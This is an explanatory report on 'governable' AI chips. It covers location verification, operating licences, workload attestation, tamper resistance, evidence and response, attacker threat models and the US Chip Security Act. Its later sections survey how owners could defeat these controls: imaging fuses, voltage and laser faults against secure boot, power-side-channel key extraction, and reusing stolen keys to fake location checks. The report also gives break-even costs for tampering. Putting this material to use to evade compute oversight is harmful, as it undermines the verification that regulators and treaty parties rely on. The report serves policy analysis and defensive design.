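# Tamper Resistance, Tamper Evidence and Tamper Response in Governable AI Chips

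## What a governable AI chip is, and three ways to deal with tampering

A governable AI chip is a data-centre processor with built-in functions that let someone other than its owner check or limit what the owner does with it. This could be the manufacturer, a regulator, or a foreign government that has signed an agreement about AI. Chips on the market already contain some of the necessary parts, and researchers have proposed designs for the rest. These functions are difficult to protect because the owner has physical possession of the chip. Tampering means physical or electrical interference that changes what hardware does or reveals secret information stored in it, and an owner with a laboratory and enough time can attempt both.

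### Why rules attach to chips

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. This work consists mostly of vast numbers of multiplications and additions done in parallel. The best-known kind of AI chip is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), such as Nvidia's H100, which has 80 billion transistors. Developers of the most advanced models need these chips in large numbers, and O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of more than 100,000 H100s in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*.

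Processors are physical objects, so they are harder to move across a border than data or algorithms, which can be emailed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) names three properties that make computing power practical to regulate. It is detectable because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, excludable because a government can deny someone the chips, and quantifiable because the number of arithmetic operations gives a rough measure of what a developer could build. The supply chain is also narrow. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML supplies essential manufacturing machines. Fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2023 was a high-end AI chip, so a rule aimed at those chips would leave nearly all other electronics unaffected.

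This concentration may not last, as Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all started their own chip projects. Ansari warns that the period in which a few manufacturers could put a new function into most of the world's AI chips is about as long as it would take to develop and spread that function. Engineering would take 18 months to four years, and it would take roughly four more years before enough of the new chips were in use.

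### What the mechanisms do

A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into or around an AI chip that verifies or enforces a rule about the chip's location, use or owner. It may sit in a network card or switch instead of the accelerator, and some versions need only new firmware, the low-level code that runs a device. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, cites as precedents the iPhone, whose hardware blocks unauthorised applications, and Google's remote checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. It also cites a bad precedent, the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip of the 1990s, which had a back door that gave the government access to private communications.

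**Location verification** estimates where a chip is from the time it takes to answer a message. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, the chip signs it with a unique secret key, and the server times the round trip. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of *t* seconds puts the chip at most *ct*/2 away, where *c* is the speed of light. A reply within 10 milliseconds places the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Measurements from several servers narrow the area. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judges this method the most robust of the feasible options when combined with physical inspections to follow up leads, but finds significant shortcomings.

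**Operating licences** are signed, expiring permissions without which a chip stops or slows down. The scheme is also called "offline licensing". The issuer signs each licence with a private key, and the chip checks the signature with the matching public key, which is stored in memory that nobody should be able to rewrite. Each licence contains the ID number of the one chip it is for, so that owners cannot share it, and a serial number that must be higher than the last, so that they cannot reuse old licences. A meter or clock inside the chip determines when the licence runs out. Intel already sells a similar scheme, Intel On Demand, in which customers buy licences to unlock features of a processor.

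**Workload attestation** produces a signed record of what a chip has computed. The record might give only a count of operations, or it might distinguish AI training from other work or confirm more specific facts, for example that a developer ran a particular safety test. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose general-purpose models took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, but Ansari finds that regulators in the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported figures.

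Of the three, location verification is closest to becoming law. Bill Foster, a US congressman who once designed chips, originally wanted rules for tracking chips and for stopping unlicensed ones from starting up, Reuters reported in May 2025. The Chip Security Act, which he cosponsors, covers location and would accept facility inspections, company attestations or timed signals. The US chip industry's trade association called the Act's requirements "potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia, a member of that association, had privately told Foster it could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

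### The assumption they share

The security of all these mechanisms depends on a root of trust, a small part of the chip that holds a secret key and fixed code, and on which all the chip's other security claims rest. *ZTEE2 Supply Chains*, from Flashbots, a research company that works on blockchain infrastructure, describes it as a signing key embedded in the hardware together with the logic for using that key. When the chip powers up, the root of trust checks the firmware before the chip runs it. It also lets the chip produce attestations, which are signed statements about its identity, software or use that a remote party can check with the chip's public key.

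A valid signature shows that something holding the private key signed this exact message. It cannot show that the key exists only in the original chip, or that the numbers in the message were true when the chip signed them.

| Mechanism | What the checking party relies on | What a tampering owner could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Only this chip can sign the reply | Another device with a copy of the key answers from an approved site while the chip works elsewhere |
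| Operating licence | The chip holds the issuer's real public key, measures time or work correctly, and stops on expiry | The chip accepts forged licences, undercounts, or never stops |
| Workload attestation | The meters are accurate, and only this chip can sign the record | A correctly signed record describes less work, or different work |

The mechanisms in the table need two kinds of protection, secrecy and integrity. Location verification depends above all on secrecy, since an owner who can read the key can answer location checks from anywhere. The core of a licensing scheme needs no secret in the chip, because the issuer's key is public. It does need integrity, meaning that the owner must not be able to replace that key, turn back the clock or disconnect the circuit that halts the chip. Workload attestation needs both secrecy and integrity.

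Most commercial hardware security is not meant to stop the buyer of a device from tampering with it. O'Gara and colleagues point out that much of the field developed to protect users' privacy from outside attackers, whereas with governable chips the user is the possible attacker. CNAS likewise warns that manufacturers do not typically design commercial mechanisms to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access. An earlier CNAS report, *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), described adequate hardware security as the primary technical challenge for the whole approach.

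### Resistance, evidence and response

A tamper-resistant chip is costly to interfere with. Whether a chip counts as resistant always depends on the attacker's budget. O'Gara and colleagues call measures "resistant" if they put tampering out of reach of some relevant attackers but not all.

Tamper evidence means that tampering leaves traces that an inspection or a remote check can find. It does not prevent tampering by itself. A seal that breaks when someone lifts a cover is tamper-evident even if it is easy to break, as long as nobody can restore it convincingly.

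Tamper response is an automatic reaction to detected interference. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the reaction can range from deleting sensitive information on the chip, which engineers call zeroization, to permanent self-destruction.

"Tamper-proof" causes more confusion. O'Gara and colleagues reserve it for measures that make tampering impossible within the means of any relevant attacker. Nobody has shown that an AI chip meets this standard. Other sources use the term loosely, sometimes for a goal and sometimes for a type of device. CNAS uses "tamper-proofing" for the later stage of development at which physical inspections become less necessary. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) calls its enclosure tamper-proof but describes a box that detects an intrusion and wipes its secrets, which is tamper response.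 *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) applies the same label to that design. Even O'Gara and colleagues, soon after giving their strict definition, use the word for a memory that erases itself when attacked. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong target and argues for tamper-evident assurance of the kind international nuclear inspectors use.

### One chip without a licence

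Suppose a company owns 10,000 accelerators, each of which needs a new operating licence every month. The issuer has stopped sending licences because the company broke the terms of sale, but the company wants to keep the chips running. It can't forge a licence by taking a chip apart, because the issuer's private key was never in the chip. It has to attack a part that enforces the licence, such as the stored public key, the clock, or the circuit that stops the chip.

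**Resistance** makes that attack expensive. The company must first pay for research to find a method that works, at a cost *R*, and then pay *m* for each chip it alters, counting the chips it ruins. If a month-to-month life without licences is worth *v* per chip, altering *n* chips pays off when

*R*/*n* + *m* < *v*.

A $20 million research effort spread over 10,000 chips adds only $2,000 to the cost of each. For a large owner, the main cost is therefore *m*, the labour and risk of repeating the attack on every chip, which is also the least well-known figure. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think that nation-states can probably defeat the best current enclosures, but find it difficult to estimate the cost of attacking each additional device. Resistance also delays an attacker, which has some value because an accelerator stays useful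 for only about three years. But once the company has defeated the protection, it can run the chips as it likes, and the issuer has no way of knowing.

**Evidence** lets the issuer find out that a chip has been tampered with. Suppose the company gets its chips running, but in doing so breaks seals that it cannot replace, or destroys a key that the chip needs to answer a remote check. An inspector who visits six months later finds the damage, but the company has already had six months of unlicensed computing, and the chips will keep working unless somebody takes them away. For this reason *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats tamper-evident chips as something to pair with enforcement. If a chip stops answering remote checks, it might simply have failed, so someone still has to go and look. The threat of discovery also won't deter an owner that is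 willing to break the rules openly.

**Response** aims to take away the benefit of the attack. Sensors detect that someone is opening the enclosure, and a circuit reacts before the intruder reaches the licence check. Erasing the chip's signing key would stop the company from producing false attestations, but the company wants the chip for computation, which it may still be able to do without the key. To keep the licence binding, the reaction must disable the accelerator itself or erase something it cannot run without. The company then has 10,000 chips that it cannot use or safely open. False alarms are a risk to honest owners, because even if they are rare for any one chip, they could destroy expensive hardware in a large cluster. A response also doesn't help if the sensors miss the intrusion or have no power when it happens.

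Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are the most developed proposal for combining these protections. A guarantee processor, which outsiders can audit, watches the data and instructions going in and out of the AI chip and checks them against agreed rules. A secure enclosure, a physical barrier that resists, records or reacts to intrusion, surrounds both the guarantee processor and the AI chip. One enclosure might hold a single accelerator or many. The rules are software, so the parties can change them later if enough of the designated stakeholders approve. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could block any chip that has missed a regular update, for instance one due every three months. Petrie and Aarne would accept a tamper-evident enclosure where the aim is only to verify what an owner has done. For promises about future use, such as the licence in the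 example, they want an enclosure that permanently disables the accelerator before an intruder can bypass the rules. In April 2026, Ansari described the design as technically plausible but still lacking a working prototype.

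## Who might tamper, and how much protection each purpose needs

How much protection a chip needs depends on who owns it and what the rule is for. A seal that deters a cloud company from cheating may do nothing to stop a government that has already decided to leave a treaty. Similarly, a spy may still be able to open one chip even if its lock makes altering 10,000 of them too expensive. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, which describes the attacker they expect, including its goals, its budget and whether it cares about being detected.

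### Covert and open adversaries

In *Secure, Governable Chips*, CNAS separates minimally, covertly and openly adversarial contexts, according to how far the owner would go. Roughly, a minimally adversarial owner has little reason to break the rule, so the protection mostly has to deal with carelessness and easy software tricks. A covertly adversarial owner will cheat if it expects to escape detection, and an openly adversarial owner will cheat even though everyone can see it. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a mechanism, which includes companies evading regulations as well as hostile countries.

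CNAS would introduce the mechanisms in stages. Early firmware-based licences would only be an extra precaution for exports that were already going ahead. Tamper-evident chips could be enough where inspectors can visit occasionally. The mechanisms would need substantial testing before being relied on for exports of controlled chips to China, and CNAS suggests starting with a public prize for finding security flaws in today's AI chips.

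Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell introduced the idea of a covert adversary in cryptography in 2007. Until then, cryptographers had mostly designed protocols either for participants who follow the rules but try to learn more than they should, or for participants who will do anything. Protocols for the second group are safer but tend to be slow. A covert adversary may break any rule but wants to avoid detection. A protocol for such participants can leave cheating possible, as long as the honest parties catch each attempt with at least some known probability.

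If *p* is the chance of detection, *L* the penalty and *g* the gain, cheating does not pay when

*p*·*L* > *g*.

A 10% chance of detection is therefore enough if the penalty is more than ten times the gain. (This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain after detection. If not, a smaller penalty is enough.) The condition is useful for chips because tamper evidence only has to raise *p*, the chance of detection. But somebody also has to look for the evidence, and the penalty has to be one that the owner cannot ignore.

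### Four purposes

Petrie and Aarne use the distinction between covert and overt adversaries to analyse four purposes that a flexHEG could serve. The last column of the table applies their rule, which pairs tamper evidence with past use and tamper response with future use. The entry for model weights reflects that a single theft is enough to compromise them.

| Purpose | Likely attacker | Chips it must compromise | Protection that suffices |
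|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic oversight | An AI developer that wants to avoid detection | Enough to matter, but few enough to hide | Evidence, with random inspections |
| Treaty verification | A state that wants to avoid detection | Enough for a secret project | Evidence that a state laboratory cannot fake or repair |
| Treaty enforcement | A state that may break the treaty openly | Thousands or millions | Response that disables the accelerator |
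| Protection of model weights | An outside spy or a rogue employee | One | Strong resistance, and a response that erases secrets in time |

Under domestic oversight, the developer has to worry about its own whistleblowers. Petrie and Aarne expect it to share the secret with only a few trusted employees and to favour methods with an innocent explanation. It might exploit a firmware flaw that could pass for an accident, or an ambiguity in the rules that lets a training run count as something else. If inspectors choose chips at random, the developer can physically alter only as many as it could plausibly report lost. Petrie and Aarne cite Volkswagen as an example of this type of deception, but dozens of employees there worked on the modifications that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests. Because that is more than a few people, fear of whistleblowers may be a weaker safeguard than Petrie and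 Aarne suggest.

A state under a verification treaty is also a covert adversary, because a state ready to break the treaty openly would have no reason to deceive the verifiers. A covert state could assign hundreds of specialists to tampering. It may also have helped design or manufacture the protection, since the parties to a treaty are unlikely to trust hardware that only their rivals built. It could then plant a weakness in advance, such as an enclosure that a particular kind of laser attack can defeat. Petrie and Aarne think such flaws may be very difficult to rule out, so they rely partly on intelligence agencies and random inspections.

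The number of chips a secret project needs depends on what the state wants to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips in 56 days, and Meta used 16,000 H100s for the largest Llama 3 model. Both models date from 2024, and leading developers now use far more chips. Still, a state that diverted 2,000 chips from a declared stock of 100,000 would have to hide only 2% of that stock.

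Treaty enforcement is harder because the state may stop caring about detection. Petrie and Aarne imagine thousands of technical experts searching for flaws. If they find one in the rule-checking software, the state may be able to exploit it on every chip it owns, whereas a hardware flaw would still require repeating the work on each device. A system that can disable accelerators is also a target for foreign sabotage, which could be as subtle as small errors that slow down a rival's research. Petrie and Aarne compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges.

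The likely tamperer is usually the chip's owner, but owners normally want to protect model weights, the learned numbers needed to run a model. The attacker in that case is an outsider or a disloyal employee. Compromising one device in a data centre could be enough to copy the whole model. Evidence of the intrusion might help the owner find the thief, but it would not undo the copying.

### Past use and future use

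Suppose a country declares 50,000 chips and reports every three months that none of them took part in a large training run. An inspector then finds that someone has opened the enclosures of 500 chips. The other parties can no longer believe the reports from those chips, but they have learned that the country probably cheated. Verification is meant to tell compliance from violation, and a broken enclosure serves that purpose even though it did not keep the intruder out. The method does not have to catch every case, either. Petrie and Aarne ask only that nobody can tamper with a large number of devices without detection.

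A training run as long as DeepSeek's would fit between two quarterly inspections, so timing is the weak point here, as it was for the issuer of the monthly licences.

Now suppose that the country has promised to stay below a training limit for ten years, and that the chips enforce the limit themselves. In the third year a new government publicly withdraws from the agreement, so inspectors have nothing to discover. If the enclosures only record intrusion, engineers can remove the limit and keep using all 50,000 chips, which means the limit holds only while the government wants to keep the promise. If the enclosures instead disable each chip before engineers can remove its limit, the government can't use those chips to exceed the limit even after it withdraws.

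External sanctions can sometimes have the same effect. When a state breaks the rules openly, *p* equals 1, so the covert adversary's condition becomes *L* > *g*. But a government that withdraws openly has probably already decided it can bear the penalty.

### When an attack pays

The earlier calculation for the company without a licence left out the risk of a penalty, which *p* and *L* now add. If *F* is the cost of developing the attack, *c* the cost of carrying it out on one chip and *v* the gain from each chip, altering *N* chips pays when

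*N*·*v* > *F* + *N*·*c* + *p*·*L*.

If *v* is greater than *c*, the owner breaks even at

*N* = (*F* + *p*·*L*) / (*v* − *c*).

If *c* is greater than *v*, the owner loses money on every chip, and no number of chips will make up for it.

In this invented example, unrestricted use of a chip is worth $20,000, developing the attack costs $20 million, altering each chip costs $2,000, and there is no penalty. The owner gains $18,000 per chip before development costs, so the attack is profitable above about 1,100 chips. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers changes.

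| Change | Break-even number of chips | Net result of altering 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 1,100 | Gain of $1.78 billion |
| Development cost doubles to $40 million | About 2,200 | Gain of $1.76 billion |
| 50% chance of a $100 million penalty | About 3,900 | Gain of $1.73 billion |
| Cost per chip rises to $15,000 | 4,000 | Gain of $480 million |
| Cost per chip rises to $40,000 | Never pays | Loss of $2.02 billion |

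For the owner of 100,000 chips, the fine and a doubled development cost both make almost no difference. With a 50% chance of detection, the fine would have to exceed $3.5 billion to deter this owner. Raising the cost per chip above $20,000 would deter them without any fine.

Researchers who break one chip in a laboratory show mainly that somebody can afford *F*, but *c* matters more for most rules about chip use. Petrie and Aarne say that *c* depends on the success rate of the modification, the availability of equipment, and the time and money each device takes. An attack that costs $2,000 per attempt but works on only one chip in ten costs $20,000 per usable chip, not counting the nine it may have ruined. That alone would make the attack pointless in the invented example.

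Software attacks are dangerous for the same reason. Once somebody has found a flaw, applying it to another chip costs almost nothing, and a strong enclosure will not prevent the attack. Development costs can also fall, because a later attacker may be able to buy an existing method.

The calculation treated *p* as fixed, but random inspections are more likely to find tampering if the owner has altered more chips. A covert owner therefore has to alter enough chips to recover the development cost, but few enough to avoid detection. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips could report 1% of them lost without arousing suspicion. It could then alter 1,000 chips, slightly fewer than the 1,100 it needs to break even. With a cheaper attack or a larger fleet, it could break even.

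None of this applies when one success is enough. If stolen model weights are worth $500 million, a $20 million attack on one chip is worthwhile, even if it destroys the chip. Stealing one chip's key, by contrast, lets an attacker impersonate only that chip, so hiding thousands of chips would require stealing thousands of keys. But if an attacker steals a key that authorises many devices, such as the one an issuer uses to sign operating licences, the protection on each chip hardly matters.

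A state's incentive to tamper is also hard to put in dollars, because a government may value a military advantage far above the market price of computing. Petrie and Aarne set a looser standard: a flexHEG is secure enough if getting around it is not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. They cite the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent, saying that surprise inspections made cheating less worthwhile. This is a poor example because the Convention has no inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

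### Export control and the Chip Security Act

US export controls are the first real case where lawmakers have had to decide how much protection to demand. Smugglers of AI chips already behave like covert adversaries. The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes a prosecution in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers in a warehouse and used hair dryers to remove and reattach labels.

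Bill Huizenga, a Republican congressman from Michigan, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require exported AI chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that lets the US government check whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. *Chip Security Act 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) defined such a mechanism as any software, firmware, hardware or physical security mechanism. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026 kept that wording and added examples, such as periodic on-site audits.

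*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June, would add a similar text to the annual defence bill and spells out the alternatives in more detail. An American company, or another organisation that the Commerce Secretary considers reliable, could attest that all the chips are accounted for if it keeps them under continuous and secure control through repair and disposal. The Secretary could also accept any other method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chips. An exporter might therefore comply without changing the chip, and the definition sets no level of tamper resistance.

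Both the 2025 bill and its successors leave the prevention of tampering to a later assessment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the deadlines:

| Step | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee text |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanisms become compulsory | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
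| Stronger mechanisms, if the Secretary finds them appropriate | The Secretary must require them | The Secretary may require them, within two years of the assessment |

Under the committee's text, stronger protection might not become compulsory until four years after the Act becomes law, if at all. Huizenga's June amendment keeps these deadlines and lists what the assessment must cover, including methods that prevent tampering, their effect on performance and any new vulnerabilities they might introduce. The Secretary would also have to estimate the cost of tampering with chips "at-scale". This would mean estimating *F* and *c* in the break-even calculation, which nobody has yet published for an AI chip.

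Until then, the Act would rely mostly on tamper evidence. The committee's text calls for a rule requiring companies to tell the Commerce Department when a mechanism cannot confirm that a chip is where it should be, including when there are signs of tampering. The June amendment says only that the rule "may" include this duty. It also does not direct the Secretary to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to hardware.

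This may be enough for one of the two parties in smuggling. A reseller in a country that cooperates with the United States is a covert adversary, because it has a business to lose and prosecutors can reach it. Regular location checks raise its risk of detection. The final user in China faces little risk from American courts. It has plenty of time to take the chip apart, and if nothing disables the chip, it can keep using it after the location checks have exposed the diversion. Tamper protection here mainly needs to keep the signing keys secret, because a reseller that could obtain copies cheaply would still appear to comply.

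Critics disagree about whether the requirements are too strict or too weak. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the trade body that doubted they were feasible, also called them new and untested. Foster's contrary account of Nvidia's view comes from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*. According to Newsroom America's summary of the interview, Foster said that Nvidia's representatives never put their assurance in writing, and the company did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster's account is right, it concerns only whether Nvidia can track chips, and stopping a determined owner from interfering with the tracking is harder.

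Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, objects that "periodic" audits need not be random. An owner who knows when the auditors are coming can move incriminating equipment beforehand. The objection is sound, and Petrie and Aarne also assume random inspections when they argue that a covert owner could alter only a few chips. The government's own costs are a minor issue. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimated that the committee's version would require about $12 million in spending through 2031, if Congress provides the money.

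The committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026 (bill tracker wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). By July its supporters were trying to attach it and two other export measures to the defence bill. Beijing denounced the move as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

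Five days later a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026) lists the Chip Security Act among the bill's contents and cites a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the new controls within days. The House had not voted as of 8 December, but Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026) reported that it could vote that week. The article also quotes Chris McGuire, a former White House official, who says that the bill would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. A customer who rents computing time over the internet does not need to smuggle a chip or tamper with one, and a location check would not reveal this use because the chip stays where it is supposed to be.

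## Protecting keys and firmware inside the chip

The main secret to protect inside the chip is the signing key, and the main thing to protect from alteration is the firmware that controls what the chip signs. Makers of bank cards and games consoles have protected both keys and firmware for decades, and AI chips already contain many of the same security mechanisms.

### From power-on to a signed statement

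In secure boot, a chip starts by running code stored in mask ROM. The contents of this memory are part of the chip's wiring pattern, so neither the owner nor the maker can change the code after manufacture. The code loads the firmware, usually from a separate rewritable memory, and checks the maker's signature before letting the firmware run.

To make this check, the fixed code first computes a hash of the firmware, a short fingerprint that differs if even a single bit of the firmware changes. It then uses the maker's public key to test whether the maker signed that hash. If the test fails, the chip does not start.

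Firmware has a great deal of control over an AI chip. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that each Nvidia GPU contains 10 to 40 small management processors, some of which power a system processor with access to everything in the GPU, including its memory controllers. The H100 also has counters for operations and data transfers, which could be used for workload attestation. But Ansari notes that Nvidia designed these counters for debugging and that firmware can access them. An owner who got modified firmware past the check might therefore be able to report false totals without knowing any secret key.

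The signature check itself can be faulty. In February 2025 Google found that AMD processors used an insecure hash to check signatures on microcode, the code that defines a processor's lowest-level operations. According to a timeline on the security blog Unmitigated Risk, attackers could load malicious microcode even on machines running SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for confidential data. Like other software attacks, this one was easy to repeat on every machine, but AMD fixed the flaw with an update.

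A signature check accepts old firmware, because the maker signed that too. Chips with rollback protection store a number *r* that can only go up, and they accept firmware version *v* only if *v* > *r*. If version 7 has a security flaw, the maker releases version 8 and raises *r* to 7. The chip then refuses version 7 and all earlier versions. The serial numbers on operating licences work the same way.

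Rollback protection works only if the owner installs the new version. An owner who wants to keep the flaw in version 7 can refuse to update, so *r* never rises. To prevent this, either the verifier must reject statements from chips that still run version 7, or the chip must stop working when it misses an update.

Once the firmware is running, the chip needs a key to sign with. It can read one from permanent memory, or it can derive one from a stored secret *s* and the hash of the firmware *F*:

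*k* = KDF(*s*, hash(*F*)).

KDF stands for key derivation function, a calculation that is easy to run but infeasible to reverse. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, publishes a scheme of this kind called DICE. Under DICE, modified firmware produces a different key, which the maker never certified, so the verifier will reject the firmware's statements even if an owner gets it past the signature check. The modified firmware can still run the chip without a licence, because that doesn't depend on the verifier accepting its statements.

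The last step is attestation. The verifier sends a random number, and the chip returns a signed statement that contains the number, the firmware's fingerprint and version, and whatever else the mechanism reports. Including the random number shows that the statement is not an old one being reused. The verifier then checks the signature, checks for a certificate showing that the maker registered this key, confirms that the maker has not revoked it, and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved firmware.

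| Link in the chain | What an attacker gains by defeating it |
|---|---|
| Fixed start-up code | Control of every later step on that chip |
| Firmware signature check | Firmware that ignores licences or reports false totals |
| Rollback protection | Genuine old firmware with a known flaw |
| Device key | The ability to sign any statement in the chip's name, from any machine |
| Check against the maker's records | Acceptance of an invented device, or of a key the maker has revoked |

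According to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024), before accepting such a statement, a verifier has to believe that the chip's design is sound and that the factory followed it. The verifier also has to believe that nobody, including the maker, copied the secret during manufacture, that an attacker with physical access can't extract it cheaply, and that the chip's computations don't leak it.

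### What one stolen key is worth

An ordinary computer with a stolen key could answer location checks in place of an AI chip, because answering them takes very little computing.

The damage depends on which secret the attacker has. A key derived from one version of the firmware is valid only for that version, so the maker can recover by releasing a new version and telling verifiers to reject the old one. But an attacker who has extracted the underlying secret *s* can also calculate the key for every future version, so the only remedy is to revoke the chip.

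Revocation requires someone to notice the theft. If the original and the copy both answer challenges, the verifier may see one identity in two places at once. A careful owner can avoid this by keeping the diverted chip off the network, so that only the copy answers and the signed messages would look normal.

Hiding thousands of chips requires thousands of stolen keys only if the verifier keeps a register and counts each key toward only one declared chip. A cloud customer normally wants to know only whether a machine is genuine, and a verifier that checks nothing more might accept the same stolen key from a thousand fake machines.

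Whether the chip survives the extraction also matters. A smuggler who destroys an accelerator to read its key can use the key to impersonate the chip, but no longer has a working chip to smuggle. Destructive methods are useful mainly where one key can support many false claims, or where the key unlocks something valuable, such as stolen model weights.

### Hiding the key from a microscope

Many chips store their secrets in fuses, tiny links that a burst of current breaks permanently. An intact link can represent 0 and a broken one 1. The pattern remains when the power is off, and an attacker with suitable equipment can see which links are broken. Bellemare therefore regards fuses as prone to imaging attacks and would prefer to store no key, using a physically unclonable function (PUF) to regenerate it from manufacturing variations each time the chip starts.

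Unlike a fuse, an antifuse starts as a thin insulating layer, and a high voltage creates a conducting path through it. The path is much smaller than a broken fuse and harder to find, but it can still be found. In January 2025 the security company IOActive reported that it had read antifuse memory in the RP2350, a Raspberry Pi microcontroller. Raspberry Pi had offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the chip, and other entrants succeeded by different methods. All the attacks required physical access. Because the RP2350 costs about a dollar and its maker invited the attacks, we can infer little from the result about how long a data-centre GPU would resist attack. The result does show that attackers can extract a secret from a chip even if it has antifuses, signature checks and attack sensors.

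Designers can make imaging less useful by encrypting the stored key and scattering the decryption secret through the chip's logic. An attacker then has to recover both the encrypted key and the secret.

A dense mesh of fine wires in the chip's upper metal layers, above the sensitive circuits, shields the wiring that carries the key when the chip is in use. The chip sends changing signals through the mesh and checks that the output matches the expected values. Someone who cuts through the mesh to place a probe will probably break or short a wire, and the chip can then stop running or erase the key.

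The shield protects only the side of the chip it covers. Data-centre GPUs are mounted face down, with the back of the silicon towards the cooler, so removing the cooler and lid exposes the unshielded side first. Attackers can work through the back, although this also takes specialised equipment.

O'Gara and colleagues say that two tools that can be used to attack chips are getting cheaper: scanning electron microscopes, which can image a chip's structure, and focused ion beams, which can add or remove material. Chipmakers need such tools to find manufacturing faults, so the industry cannot keep them from everyone. The complexity of advanced chips offers some protection, because smaller features and more metal layers make it harder to locate the right circuit. But it also makes it harder for an inspector to find a circuit that someone has secretly added.

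### Faults and leaks

Some attacks disturb the chip while it is running, without altering its structure. A brief change in the supply voltage can make a processor skip an instruction or compute a wrong result. If this happens during the signature check, the chip may accept firmware it should reject. Petrie and Aarne call this the most common physical attack on secure boot. Irregular clock signals and flashes of laser light can cause similar errors.

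Sensors are the first defence. A voltage monitor detects sudden dips and spikes, and a clock monitor compares the external clock with an oscillator inside the chip. Light sensors react when someone has opened the package or aims a laser at the silicon. The designer has to set a threshold for each sensor. A threshold that is too tight will stop healthy chips in a data centre, where an accelerator's power draw can change abruptly, and one that is too loose will miss small disturbances.

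Chips can also repeat important steps. If one disturbance defeats a single check with probability *q*, and a chip makes *k* independent checks, an attempt succeeds with probability *q*<sup>*k*</sup>. The table uses invented figures, in which *q* is 1% and an attacker with one set of equipment makes one attempt per second.

| Number of independent checks | Average time per chip | Time for 10,000 chips |
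|---|---|---|
| One | 100 seconds | 12 days |
| Two | 2.8 hours | 3.2 years |
| Three | 12 days | 317 years |

The estimate *q*<sup>*k*</sup> understates the attacker's chances, because checks that run one after another in the same way may all fail to the same disturbance. To make the checks more independent, designers randomise their timing and write them in different ways. They can also make the chip lock itself after a set number of failed starts, so the attacker no longer has unlimited attempts.

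In lockstep designs, two processors run the same instructions and a circuit compares their results, so it can detect a disturbance that affects only one of them. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three guarantee processors from different manufacturers, with a two-thirds vote to settle disagreements. This would also protect against a flaw planted by one manufacturer. However, they warn that more processors may increase the chance that a single compromised one could sabotage the chip.

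Getting past secure boot this way usually works for only one start, because the chip checks the firmware again the next time it powers up. The owner must either repeat the attack at every restart or leave equipment attached to each machine, where an inspector might find it. Extracting a key avoids this problem because the copied key keeps working.

Keys can also leak without an attacker disturbing the chip. The power a chip draws depends slightly on the data it is processing, and a calculation may take longer for some keys than for others. An attacker who records the power or timing of many signatures can work out the key statistically. To remedy the timing leak, designers can write the calculation so that it always takes the same number of steps.

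Masking makes it harder for an attacker to work out secrets from the chip's power consumption. The chip splits each secret value *x* into two parts, *x* = *a* ⊕ *b*, where ⊕ compares them bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. It picks a new random *a* for each calculation. If *x* is 1011 and *a* is 0110, for example, then *b* is 1101. Neither part reveals anything about the secret by itself, so the attacker has to combine measurements of both. The number of measurements needed grows roughly exponentially with the number of parts, as long as the measurements are noisy enough. More parts also make the circuits larger and slower, which is tolerable for a signing key but impractical for the main arithmetic of an AI chip.

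Masking does not reliably stop attackers either. O'Gara and colleagues cite machine-learning techniques that defeat established defences against side-channel leaks. Bellemare notes that researchers have attacked some smartphone processors that were built to withstand both leaks and faults.

### Confidential computing and its physical limits

Confidential computing runs work in a hardware-isolated area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE), that the machine's operator cannot read or alter through software. Its main customers are companies that want to process sensitive data on rented servers without showing it to the cloud provider.

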